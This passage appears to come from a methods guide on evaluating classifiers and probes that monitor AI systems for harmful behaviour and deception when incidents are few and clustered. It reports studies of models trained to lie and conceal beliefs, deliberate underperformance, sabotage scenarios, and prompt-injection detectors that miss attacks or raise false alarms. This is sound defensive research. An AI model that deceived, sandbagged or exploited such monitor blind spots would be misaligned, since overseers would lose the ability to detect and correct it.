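Each XSTest group has 25 unsafe prompts, so every inner test had enough of them. In the constructed dataset, however, setting aside fold 1 and using fold 2 as the inner test part leaves 28 harmful transcripts for training, fewer than half of the 60 available to the final classifier. The inner test then consists only of cluster B, whose 12 transcripts are wordings of one template, so most configurations will catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

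The inner loop should therefore compare configurations by cluster-weighted recall, not by an average over folds. Only 11 clusters remain, so if configurations catch or miss whole clusters, the 50 configurations have only 12 possible scores and many will tie. The developer needs to set a tie-breaking rule before seeing the scores, such as choosing the configuration with the strongest penalty.

A smaller dataset may leave some inner folds with no harmful cluster. With four harmful clusters and one set aside, at least two of five inner folds will have none. Recall and AUC are undefined in those folds, and a program that records zero or silently skips them may distort the choice of settings. Leaving out one harmful cluster at a time in the inner loop avoids this problem. For the constructed dataset, this takes 3,006 training runs in total, which is still under an hour for a fast probe.

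It doesn't solve the underlying problem, however. With only three harmful clusters, holding out one for testing and another for choosing settings leaves each inner classifier with a single cluster to train on. The procedure then selects settings that work well for learning from one kind of attack, which may be wrong for the final classifier, which learns from three.

### When nesting is unnecessary

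In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) argue that a developer can often skip the outer loop. They tested 12 algorithms on 115 real datasets. Using half of each dataset, they chose one algorithm by its nested score and another by the ordinary cross-validation score of its best settings, a method they call flat cross-validation. They compared the accuracy of the two choices on the other half, and repeated this with six different splits. The two methods usually led to algorithms of similar quality, and Wainer and Cawley consider the difference negligible for most purposes, provided the algorithms have few settings to tune.

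They accept that the flat score is too high, a bias Cawley had examined with Talbot in 2010. But if tuning inflates every algorithm's score by about the same amount, the best algorithm still comes first. The proviso about few settings matters because an algorithm with many settings has more chances to score well by luck, so flat cross-validation may favour it unfairly.

This is compatible with Varma and Simon's result, which concerns the score a developer reports. A team that only needs to choose a probe can often use flat cross-validation, but it shouldn't publish the winning score as the probe's expected recall. With a dozen clusters, the choice of probe is also less reliable than in Wainer and Cawley's experiments. Their analysis assumes independent examples, and a search over layers, penalties and ways of averaging can easily involve more than a few settings.

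### A cheaper correction

Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a way to correct the winning score without training more classifiers. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing from the existing data with replacement. They draw single examples, but for clustered data the developer should draw whole clusters.

1. Cross-validate all 50 configurations once, and record which harmful transcripts each one flags when they are held out.
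2. Draw 12 clusters at random with replacement. Some will come up more than once, and on average 4.2 won't come up at all.
3. Find the configuration with the highest recall on the drawn clusters.
4. Record that configuration's recall on the clusters that didn't come up.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times and average the results.

In the example of 50 equally good, independent configurations, the expected result is the correct 0.60, because the clusters that weren't drawn weren't used to choose the configuration. The whole calculation needs 251 training runs, including the one for the final classifier, compared with 1,256 for the nested version.

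Tsamardinos and colleagues tested the bootstrap correction in simulations with 20 to 1,000 independent examples and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The uncorrected accuracy of the winning configuration was up to 17 points too high, with the largest errors in the smallest samples. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. Bootstrap-corrected estimates averaged 1.3 points lower than nested estimates, and the largest gap, 3.4 points, occurred with 20 examples. On real datasets, the corrected estimates were usually too low but sometimes too high.

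The correction pools results from different folds, so it suits flags better than AUC. It also can't make up for a lack of clusters. A test on four or five clusters is very small, and a thousand draws only reuse the same 12 clusters.

Two other shortcuts are unsafe with so little data. An older correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani compares the overall winner's error in each fold with that of the fold's best configuration, and adds the average difference to the estimated error. When folds are tiny, almost every fold will have some configuration that makes no errors, so the correction can double the estimate. Tsamardinos and colleagues give an example in which an estimated error of 70% becomes 140%. They also tried abandoning weak configurations partway through cross-validation. With 100 examples or fewer, this often discarded more than 95% of configurations within the first couple of folds,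 and in the worst case the final classifier's performance was 9% lower.

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2021), in *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies*, combined the bootstrap correction with grouped cross-validation. Their system trains a simple model to reproduce an anomaly detector's decisions, from as few as 10 anomalies among 867 examples. It creates artificial variants of each anomaly and keeps them in the same fold as the original. To see how much each safeguard mattered, they compared the estimated AUC with the AUC on separate test data across 258 combinations of dataset, detector and feature-selection method.

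| Grouped folds | Bootstrap correction | Discrepancy (sum of squared differences) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.05 |
| No | Yes | 0.11 |
| No | No | 0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0.88 |

Using both safeguards gave the most accurate estimates. The last two rows are puzzling. Ungrouped folds and an uncorrected winning score should each make the estimate too high, so omitting both safeguards should be worse than omitting one. The experiment supports using the two together but provides little evidence about which matters more.

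### Tuning on part of the test data

A developer can reserve some of the test data for choosing settings instead of using nested cross-validation. Whether the rest stay clean depends on which data the developer reserves.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes to detect deception and tested them on ten datasets of a language model's answers. The training examples were simple factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They varied the wording of these instructions and trained a separate probe for each version. To choose one probe for general use, they took 25 honest and 25 deceptive answers from each of three test datasets, and excluded those 150 answers from the final test. The chosen probe had an average AUC of 0.721 across the ten datasets, compared with 0.689 for a probe with standard instructions.

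Because the tuning answers were excluded from the test, the 0.721 wasn't computed on the answers used for selection. Seven of the ten datasets played no part in the selection, so they show how a probe selected on some kinds of deception performs on others. The other three supplied the tuning answers, so the selection already favoured whatever worked on their scenarios and style, and their scores measure performance on new answers from familiar sources. If one scenario produced several answers, the test may also include answers from the same scenarios as the tuning answers. For a claim about new kinds of deception, the average over the seven untouched datasets would be better evidence than the average over all ten.

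Natarajan and colleagues also picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test scores, and they present the resulting average AUC of 0.797 as a ceiling. Part of the gain comes from matching the probe to the type of deception, and part from selecting probes that scored well by chance. To check how stable the ranking was, they split each dataset into random halves and picked the best probe on one half. That probe also ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

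The ranking is therefore partly real, but the check doesn't measure how much of the gain is luck, and random halves of a dataset still share scenarios. To avoid choosing the best probe after seeing the scores, the researchers also built 16 synthetic datasets, each around one known type of deception. The probe designed for that type beat the standard probe on 12 of them.

A developer with the constructed dataset could make a similar mistake by taking two transcripts from cluster A for tuning and leaving the other 18 in the test set. No transcript would be in both sets, but tuning would favour settings that recognise the incident in cluster A. Any separate tuning set should consist of whole clusters.

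### When there are too few clusters to tune

The safest approach with very few clusters is to fix every setting before looking at any results on harmful examples, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did for their probes. Testing only one configuration avoids selection bias, so ordinary grouped cross-validation is enough. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals from their structure, adds that selection bias may also be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. Stability matters because five independent configurations were enough to raise the winning recall from 0.60 to 0.76 in the example above.

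Settings can also come from another task with more data. A team might choose the layer and penalty on thousands of public jailbreak prompts, then use the same settings for a behaviour with only five confirmed incidents. This uses none of the scarce examples, but the best settings for one behaviour may be poor for another.

The risk of borrowing a setting from another task depends on the setting. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in AUC, while the wording of the instructions explained 70.6%. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 5.8% and 71.0%. In these experiments, borrowing the instructions could have lowered AUC a lot, whereas borrowing the layer would probably have made little difference, although they compared only three layers in Gemma.

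Strong regularization is another sensible default, because it stops a probe with thousands of weights from relying heavily on details of one incident. A difference-of-means probe is simpler still, because it has no penalty to tune. It computes the average activations of the harmful examples and of the benign ones, and scores a new example by its position along the line between them. The developer should average within each harmful cluster first, because otherwise cluster A would determine a third of the harmful average.

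A developer who does compare configurations should choose the simpler one in a near-tie. For instance, the developer could choose the most strongly regularized configuration that misses at most one more cluster than the best-performing one. Tsamardinos and colleagues' correction can accommodate such a rule, as long as the developer applies the rule in every bootstrap draw.

The tuning method can also depend on the amount of data, as in a study of probes by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The table below gives one possible rule of this kind for clustered examples. Its boundaries are rough judgements.

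| Harmful clusters | Choice of settings | Estimate of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | Fix all settings in advance, or borrow them from another task | Leave out one cluster at a time |
| 6 to 20 | Compare about five similar configurations and prefer the simplest in a near-tie | Bootstrap correction by cluster, or nested cross-validation that leaves out one cluster at a time in the inner loop |
| More than 20 | Search more widely | Grouped nested cross-validation |

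The developer has to adopt the rule before seeing any scores and count clusters when applying it. Counting transcripts would put the constructed dataset in the bottom row, although it has only 12 clusters. These precautions cover only one round of development. If the developer scores successive versions on the same clusters over many rounds, luck will again inflate the winning version's score.

### Setting the threshold on benign data

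The threshold is also a setting, but a developer can choose it without using any harmful examples. Suppose reviewers can handle a false-positive rate of 1%.

1. Score 4,000 benign transcripts that the classifier didn't train on.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Place the threshold just below the 40th score, so that the classifier flags 40 of the 4,000.

If the benign transcripts are independent, the true false-positive rate will probably lie between 0.7% and 1.3%. Clustered traffic widens this range. The benign transcripts used to train the classifier are unsuitable for setting the threshold, because the classifier has learned to give them low scores. A threshold based on them would be too low and cause extra false alarms.

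In cross-validation, the developer can set each fold's threshold on benign transcripts that come from that fold's training part but were not used to fit the classifier. The final classifier also needs its own threshold. The developer can check the resulting false-positive rate on a sealed set of benign transcripts, but only if they used different transcripts to set the threshold.

Setting the threshold to reach a particular recall is much less reliable. To catch 11 of the 12 harmful clusters, the developer would place the threshold just below the score of the second-lowest cluster, so one or two unusual incidents would determine it. A developer can also use up harmful examples less obviously, by trying several false-positive rates and keeping the one where the recall looks best. This is also a choice between configurations, so it belongs in the inner loop.

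### Thresholds on new sources

The false-positive rate at a fixed threshold doubled or tripled between the two chatbot collections described earlier, and it can change far more when the new source is a different kind of text. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with four detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Three were released classifiers, and the fourth was a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to say whether each text contained an injection. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then applied the same threshold to other kinds of harmless text.

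| Detector | Prompts used to set the threshold | Emails and tables | Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1.0% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 1.0% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 1.0% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

One percent of 399 is only four prompts, so the thresholds were imprecise from the start, but chance can't explain a rise to 40%.

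The Qwen detector erred in the opposite direction. It flagged hardly any harmless documents but missed 80.5% of the attacks in which a document contained an instruction to do something else, such as reply in another language. Its AUC on the same data was 0.909, so it usually ranked attacks above harmless documents. The threshold was too high for this kind of text. Resetting it using harmless documents would allow ten times as many false alarms within the 1% limit and should catch more attacks.

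Resetting the threshold can't fix ProtectAI-v2, because its AUC on these attacks was 0.424, worse than chance. It flagged 40% of the harmless documents but only 31% of the attacks. When a detector fails on a new source, a developer therefore needs both the AUC and the rates at the threshold to know whether it needs a new threshold or retraining.

Tsatsos found similar failures when probes trained on XSTest were tested on OR-Bench, which includes 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts. At the default threshold of 0.5 for the estimated probability of harm, probes on four models flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from another collection, so a test on ordinary requests alone would have missed the problem. The OR-Bench rates don't predict false alarms in normal traffic, because the prompts were selected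 for sounding dangerous. Some labels may also be wrong, since they come from the benchmark's moderation process.

Tsatsos then set a different threshold for each probe, high enough to catch only 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. With these thresholds, the probes caught 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, compared with 59% to 81% at the default threshold. Tsatsos attributes the drop to lower scores on the new source, but part of it is probably due to each probe having trained on all 450 XSTest prompts. A probe tends to give very high scores to unsafe prompts it has trained on, so a threshold based on those scores would be too strict for new prompts, even from the same source. The experiment still gives good reason not to carry a threshold over unchanged, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new source.

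A small change in the mix of traffic can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of harmless chats and 14.5% of harmless documents, like the larger Prompt-Guard-2. If the traffic was all chats and a tenth of it changes to documents, the overall false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2.35%. The developer can correct this without harmful examples by sampling benign text from the new mix and setting the threshold again. Measuring recall at the new threshold does require harmful examples, which should come from the new source.

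Leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation lets the developer simulate such a change before deployment. For each held-out dataset, the developer sets one threshold using benign examples from the training datasets and another using a separate sample of benign examples from the held-out dataset. Comparing recall and false alarms at the two thresholds shows how much a fresh benign sample would help.

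## Stretching scarce data with benign, synthetic and substitute examples

Benign examples can improve the classifier as well as its threshold. A developer with ten harmful examples and thousands of benign ones could train on ten of each to balance the classes, or keep all the benign ones. The developer could also ask a language model to write more harmful examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested both ideas on probes trained with very few positive examples.

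### Keeping all the benign examples

The first task was detecting spam in Enron-Spam, a collection of emails, using probes on the language model Gemma-2-9b. The second was detecting dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it said when asked neutrally, using probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Each training set had two versions, one with equal numbers of positives and negatives and one with all the negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table shows the average gain from keeping all the negatives, for the five types of probe with the highest AUCs. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

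| Test data | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives help most when positives are scarce, as a difference-of-means probe illustrates. Suppose examples in each class vary around their class average with variance σ² on some feature. With n₊ independent positives and n₋ independent negatives, the estimated difference between the two averages has variance σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). With five of each, that is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 0.201σ², about the same as with ten of each. More negatives would barely reduce it further, because almost all the remaining error comes from the five positives. With 100 of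 each, the variance is already only 0.02σ², so extra negatives can't reduce it by much.

The formula assumes that the positive examples are independent. If all five come from one incident, averaging them reduces the variation within that incident but not the variation between incidents, and adding more benign examples doesn't change this.

The gain also did not clearly carry over to text messages, plausibly because a probe trained on ordinary emails learns what those emails look like, which helps little with other kinds of text. The source of the benign examples may therefore matter as much as their number. In the constructed dataset, harmless runs from the test environment that produced cluster C would be especially valuable, because they would stop the classifier from treating the environment as a sign of harm.

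A developer with ten positives couldn't repeat this evaluation, because training would use them all and leave none for testing. Half of Tyagi and Heimersheim's test set was positive, though that proportion affects neither AUC nor recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The published figures are also averages over ten random splits of the data, for the types of probe that turned out best. A developer has only one set of positives, which may be an unlucky one, and has to choose the type of probe beforehand.

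Some of their supplementary results use more positives than the stated one to ten, because they chose the penalty strength on a separate balanced pool of examples that they didn't count. A safety team should count every harmful example that influences training or tuning. The random splits could also have put emails from one spam campaign in both the training and test sets. Only the text-message test rules that out, and it is the only one that showed no clear gain.

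### Writing synthetic variants

For the second idea, GPT-4o-mini read all the available spam emails and wrote new ones, up to five at a time. For the five strongest types of probe, doubling the number of positives this way worked best. It raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, roughly as much as doubling the number of real positives. At 10 or 20 times the original number, average performance fell, especially when there were very few real emails to start with. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. They also read the generated emails and found some that were very similar to each other, although their software had rejected exact duplicates.

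The losses depended on the type of probe. Probes built on sparse features kept improving even at 10 and 20 times, but those that compare a new example with the average of each class got much worse, probably because repetitive synthetic emails pull the average towards themselves.

#### Splitting before generating

Synthetic examples can ruin an evaluation if the developer creates them before splitting the data. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found this mistake in research on predicting premature birth. A public dataset contains electrical recordings of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in premature birth. Many of the 24 machine-learning studies that used it reported near-perfect predictions. Eleven appeared to have created artificial premature cases before splitting the data, so the training set contained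 near-copies of test cases. Vandewiele and colleagues reproduced all eleven and attributed the near-perfect results to this mistake. One of the few studies they considered sound correctly classified 68% of the premature births and 71% of the full-term pregnancies.

Readers often can't tell from a publication whether the researchers avoided the problem. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews work on SMOTE, a popular method that creates new examples of the rarer class by interpolating between existing ones. In 34 of 71 papers on such methods, the researchers state that they created examples only from training data, and in 36 they don't say. In the remaining paper, the reported numbers imply that they used the whole dataset.

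The following steps prevent this leakage.

1. Divide the original harmful examples into folds by cluster.
2. In each round, generate variants only from the examples in the training part.
3. When an inner round of cross-validation chooses the settings, keep each variant in the same inner fold as its parent, the example it came from. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) gives this rule for small medical datasets.
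4. Score only original examples in the test part. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) points out that if variants remain in the test set, a classifier that has learned the quirks of synthetic text will look better than it is.

#### Sixty transcripts become 600 rows

Suppose a developer generates nine variants of each harmful transcript in the constructed dataset, bringing the total to 600 rows. Cluster A grows from 20 rows to 200, and each of the single cases I to L becomes a group of ten. There are still 12 clusters, because no variant comes from a new incident.

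With random folds, a row from one of the single cases has nine relatives, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is (1/5)⁹, or about one in two million. The chance is even smaller for the other clusters, which are larger. Practically every row now has a relative in training, compared with about 92% of harmful transcripts before the variants existed. The classifier with a recall of 0.95 on familiar clusters and 0.50 on new ones would therefore score 0.95 instead of 0.91, but it would still miss half of new attacks.

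With the grouped folds from earlier, the same variants do no harm to the estimate.

| Fold held out | Original transcripts tested | Originals in training | Variants in training | Harmful clusters in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 360 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 48 | 432 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 50 | 450 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 450 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 52 | 468 | 8 |

Generating nine variants of every transcript also leaves cluster A with a third of the harmful data. Bringing each cluster up to 20 rows instead would give them all equal shares and take 180 variants, none of them from A. But 19 of the 20 rows for each single case would then be rewordings of one transcript, and Tyagi and Heimersheim saw losses at that degree of expansion. Giving each cluster equal weight in training achieves the same balance without any new text, so it is worth trying first.

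#### Variants with several parents

A paraphrase has one parent, so the developer can generate it once and move it with that parent from fold to fold. Other variants have several parents. SMOTE might interpolate between a transcript in cluster A and one in cluster B, and the result belongs to both clusters. GPT-4o-mini was given every available positive before it wrote each new email, so every positive was a parent of each email. If a developer used that method on the whole constructed dataset, the variants would carry information from all 12 clusters, and no grouping could separate them from the held-out clusters.

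Such a method is only safe if the synthetic examples are generated again for every training set. Grouped five-fold cross-validation needs six rounds of generation, one for each fold and one for the final classifier. Nested cross-validation needs 16, because it trains on ten different sets of three folds, five sets of four, and the complete data.

PROTEUS, a system by Myrtakis and colleagues for explaining an anomaly detector's decisions, makes each synthetic example from a single parent anomaly. It adds a little random noise to the parent and discards the result if the detector no longer classifies it as anomalous. The number of variants per anomaly is tuned, with zero, three and ten as the options. With ten, a dataset of 10 anomalies has 110 anomalous rows but still only ten groups, each made up of an anomaly and its variants. Keeping each group in one fold contributed to the accurate estimates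 of AUC described earlier.

The label check in PROTEUS is harder to copy, because the detector's decision there is by definition the correct label. A paraphrase of a harmful transcript may lose the instruction that made it dangerous, and no detector can determine conclusively whether the paraphrase is still harmful. A person or a separate model has to check the variants. The classifier under development shouldn't do it, because it would keep only the variants it already recognises.

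#### Clues in synthetic text

Variants written by a model can contain wording that reveals their label. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) tested classifiers that assign patents to categories. Half of the real documents mentioned the name of a category, compared with 79% to 91% of the synthetic ones. A classifier trained on the synthetic documents could rely on the name and then fail on real documents that omit it. Synthetic attacks may similarly be more explicit about their purpose than real ones. If only the harmful class contains synthetic text, the classifier can also learn to detect the generator, so the developer should have the same model write benign variants too.

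The patent study also removed synthetic training documents that closely resembled real test documents. This is worthwhile even when the developer generates variants only from training examples, because the language model generating them may have been trained on a published jailbreak that is in the test set and could reproduce it.

Synthetic examples can also help find real ones. *SYNAPSE-G* (2025) describes a project to enforce a large number of content policies, many with hardly any labelled violations. A language model wrote examples of violations, and the system then searched for similar real content. Unlike paraphrases, real examples found this way can add new clusters. But they aren't a fair sample for measuring recall, because the search misses attacks unlike the synthetic ones, and the classifier may miss the same attacks.

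### Substitute positives

When real cases are very scarce, developers also use deliberately produced examples of similar behaviour. They can instruct a model to misbehave, set up a situation that encourages misbehaviour, or hire red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They can also train a model to misbehave, producing what researchers call a model organism.

Evaluators can add substitute examples to the training part of every fold and keep only real cases in the test part. Running the evaluation with and without the substitutes shows whether they help. A re-enactment of a real incident counts as a variant of it, so if the incident belongs to cluster A, the re-enactment has to stay out of training when A is in the test part. The same applies to attacks that red-teamers designed after reading a report of the incident.

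#### Synthetic training and human attacks

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested low-compute monitors at Anthropic for detecting prompts that seek information about biological weapons. The monitors had no real attacks to learn from. Claude models wrote all of the roughly 70,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless, following a written list of permitted and restricted content. Software then disguised many of them with jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages.

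About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts came from a fixed set of dangerous questions, disguised in ways that were partly familiar from training and partly new. Another 2,500 came from people who had tried to break through the safeguards of an earlier system. Cunningham and colleagues measured recall across false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. Retraining only the last layer of the main model worked about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% to the computation.

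These results are encouraging for synthetic training data, but the 6,500 test examples provide less evidence than 6,500 independent examples would. The 4,000 disguised prompts fall into clusters, each containing variants of one underlying question. Persistent attackers may have contributed many similar prompts to the other 2,500. Those 2,500 also include only attacks that drew a response an automated classifier judged harmful, so any attack whose harmful response it overlooked is missing. Combining the two sources in a single score could partly hide a weakness against human attacks. If recall were 95% on the disguised prompts and 60% on the human ones, the combined figure would be 82%.

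The human attackers had not faced these monitors, and Cunningham and colleagues call for tests by people who try to defeat them directly.

They also found that performance on synthetic data poorly predicted performance on the test set. Monitors with only a few retrained layers did as well on the test set as fully trained models, but had much higher error on synthetic prompts, where they looked no better than far smaller models. A developer who chose between monitors using held-out synthetic examples would have rejected some of the best ones.

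#### Training on one kind of deception and testing on another

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured how much performance a probe loses when its training examples come from a substitute source. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers in simple role-playing scenarios where the model had a reason to lie, then tested the probe on three other datasets. In two, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and must report on the trade or confirm that it was legitimate. In the third, the model is instructed to underperform deliberately on certain tasks. For comparison, they trained probes on each of these datasets and scored them by five-fold cross-validation.

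| Test dataset | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | AUC, trained on role-play | AUC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 194 | 61 | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 38 | 84 | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 375 | 246 | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Within each dataset, the training and test answers come from the same type of scenario, so the last column doesn't show how well a probe trained on real cases would detect new kinds of deception. The results suggest that a probe does well on a scenario it has trained on and anywhere from fairly well to barely better than chance on a new one. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and Yoo and Skapars removed those it labelled ambiguous (766 of 1,995 across all four datasets), which probably made every test easier.

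The role-playing data did contain information that transferred to the test datasets. Yoo and Skapars broke the probe's input into 100 components and used some of each test dataset's labels to find the few that helped most on it. Still trained on role-play but restricted to 8 to 15 components, the probe reached AUCs of about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on underperformance. In a second method, which used no test labels, a language model described what each component seemed to represent and rated how well it would transfer. This method gave AUCs of 0.881 and 0.662. The original probe had relied on features specific to role-play when better ones were available. A few real cases, set aside for tuning, might help a developer choose between such features.

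More capable models may make substitutes work better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a constructed dataset of that name and tested whether they could detect sabotage in 14 separate agent scenarios. Almost every type of probe did better on larger models, and on the largest models most had AUCs above 0.90. These scenarios are also staged, so the result shows that probes can transfer from one kind of substitute to another, but not that they transfer to real misbehaviour.

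### Doubtful labels

Substitute examples are useful only if their labels are right. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet be confident of this for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. The label therefore depends on what the model believes and intends, which is hard to establish.

A model that gives a false answer may be acting on reflex. If researchers train it to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it has probably learned a response to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A model may also be playing a part. In one MASK scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents. Its instructions reveal a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it also described its own posture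 and facial expression, as if writing a story. In other cases, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it maintained this under most questioning, so its claim might be sincere.

Instead of strategic deception, a detector could look for statements that the model knows to be false. These are easier to produce, but researchers would still have to find out what the model believes. Researchers could also label responses using the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This is sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complex deception without writing it down. But any deception that the model didn't write down would be labelled honest, so the evaluation couldn't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of words about deception.

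Agents' behaviour in realistic tasks is better evidence of what they believe, because their actions can contradict what they say, but it also has more innocent explanations. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases may work on strategic deception, but argue that nobody can check this without being confident in the labels.

#### Models trained to lie

Another workaround is to train a model to hold a known belief and conceal it. Smith and colleagues object that someone must still verify that training changed the belief and not just the answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) took up this objection in *Did you lie?*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute. They examined seven families of existing models trained to misbehave and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

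They then trained 13 models and used only answers where the chain of thought showed the hidden belief. One model believes that its user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. The table compares detectors on lies that the model was prompted to tell and on lies from these trained models. The balanced accuracies are medians, and chance is 0.5 for both measures.

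| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUC of 0.75 shows that it still ranked many lies above honest answers, so part of its collapse came from a threshold that no longer fitted. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected the lies by reading the chain of thought. The 13 models are of only seven types, built on two closely related base models, so they provide less evidence than 13 independent models would.

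#### One wrong label for a whole cluster

Doubts about reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs apply to a whole scenario, so if the label is wrong for one transcript, it is probably wrong for the others in the cluster. If each label in the constructed dataset has a 10% chance of being wrong, an average of 6 of the 60 harmful labels will be wrong, whether errors affect single transcripts or whole clusters. But the actual number will vary more if errors affect whole clusters.

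1. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the number of wrong labels is √(60 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 2.3.
2. If every cluster shares one label, it is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 670), or 7.8, where 670 is the sum of the squared cluster sizes.
3. With shared labels there is a 28% chance of no errors at all (0.9¹²). But there is also a 10% chance that cluster A is wrong, and with it a third of the harmful examples.

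Shared errors can also lead a developer to choose the wrong classifier. In another dataset with the same cluster sizes, the three largest clusters might be role-play mislabelled as deception. A classifier that detects only role-play would then catch 40 of the 60 transcripts, a recall of 67%, while one that catches every genuine case and ignores role-play would have a recall of 33%. Grouped cross-validation doesn't expose the mistake, because when one role-play cluster is held out for testing, the classifier learns the same error from the other two. Cluster-weighted recall would rank the two classifiers correctly, at 25% and 75%, but only because the mislabelled clusters are few.

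A second person can check the labels by reading two or three transcripts from each of the 12 clusters, which takes less time than reviewing all 60. If a cluster's label is still in doubt, the developer should report the score with and without that cluster. In the invented results for grouped folds, the classifier caught 43 of 60 transcripts, a recall of 72%. Leaving out cluster C would raise recall to 79%, and leaving out cluster A would lower it to 62.5%.

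## How much a few clusters can prove

If a classifier flagged all 60 harmful transcripts in the constructed dataset, and every label was right, its recall on new incidents could still plausibly be below 80%. The 60 transcripts come from only 12 clusters, and 12 successes don't rule out a failure rate of one in five.

### When the classifier misses nothing

A classifier with true recall r catches all of n independent harmful cases with probability rⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for r gives the lowest recall reasonably compatible with a perfect result.

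1. rⁿ = 0.05
2. r = 0.05^(1/n)

A classifier with lower recall than this would get a perfect result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this value a one-sided 95% lower limit, because a developer who always calculates it this way will set the limit above the true recall in at most 5% of evaluations.

| What the developer counts as one case | n | Lower limit on recall after a perfect result |
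|---|---|---|
| Each transcript | 60 | 0.95 |
| Each cluster | 12 | 0.78 |
| Each cluster in a sealed test of four | 4 | 0.47 |

Counting transcripts instead of clusters raises the lower bound on recall from 78% to 95%. The sealed test is weak because it has only four clusters, and a classifier with 50% recall would pass it without a miss one time in 16.

The same calculation gives the number of independent cases a developer needs to show a particular recall. The table also covers results with one or two misses.

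| Recall to be shown | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A team testing a good classifier will often need the larger numbers of cases. A classifier with a true recall of 95% catches all 29 cases only 23% of the time, so a team that collects only 29 will usually fail to show that recall is at least 90%. The team has to fix the number of cases in advance. If it adds another 17 cases whenever the first 29 produce one miss, a classifier with a recall of exactly 90% will pass 7% of the time instead of 5%.

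The limit of 0.78 is valid only if the developer tests one fixed classifier and earlier scores on the same clusters did not influence it. Cross-validation scores the 12 clusters with several classifiers, so in that case 0.78 is an approximation.

The clusters also have to be an independent sample of the incidents the classifier will face, not just the ones an earlier monitor caught.

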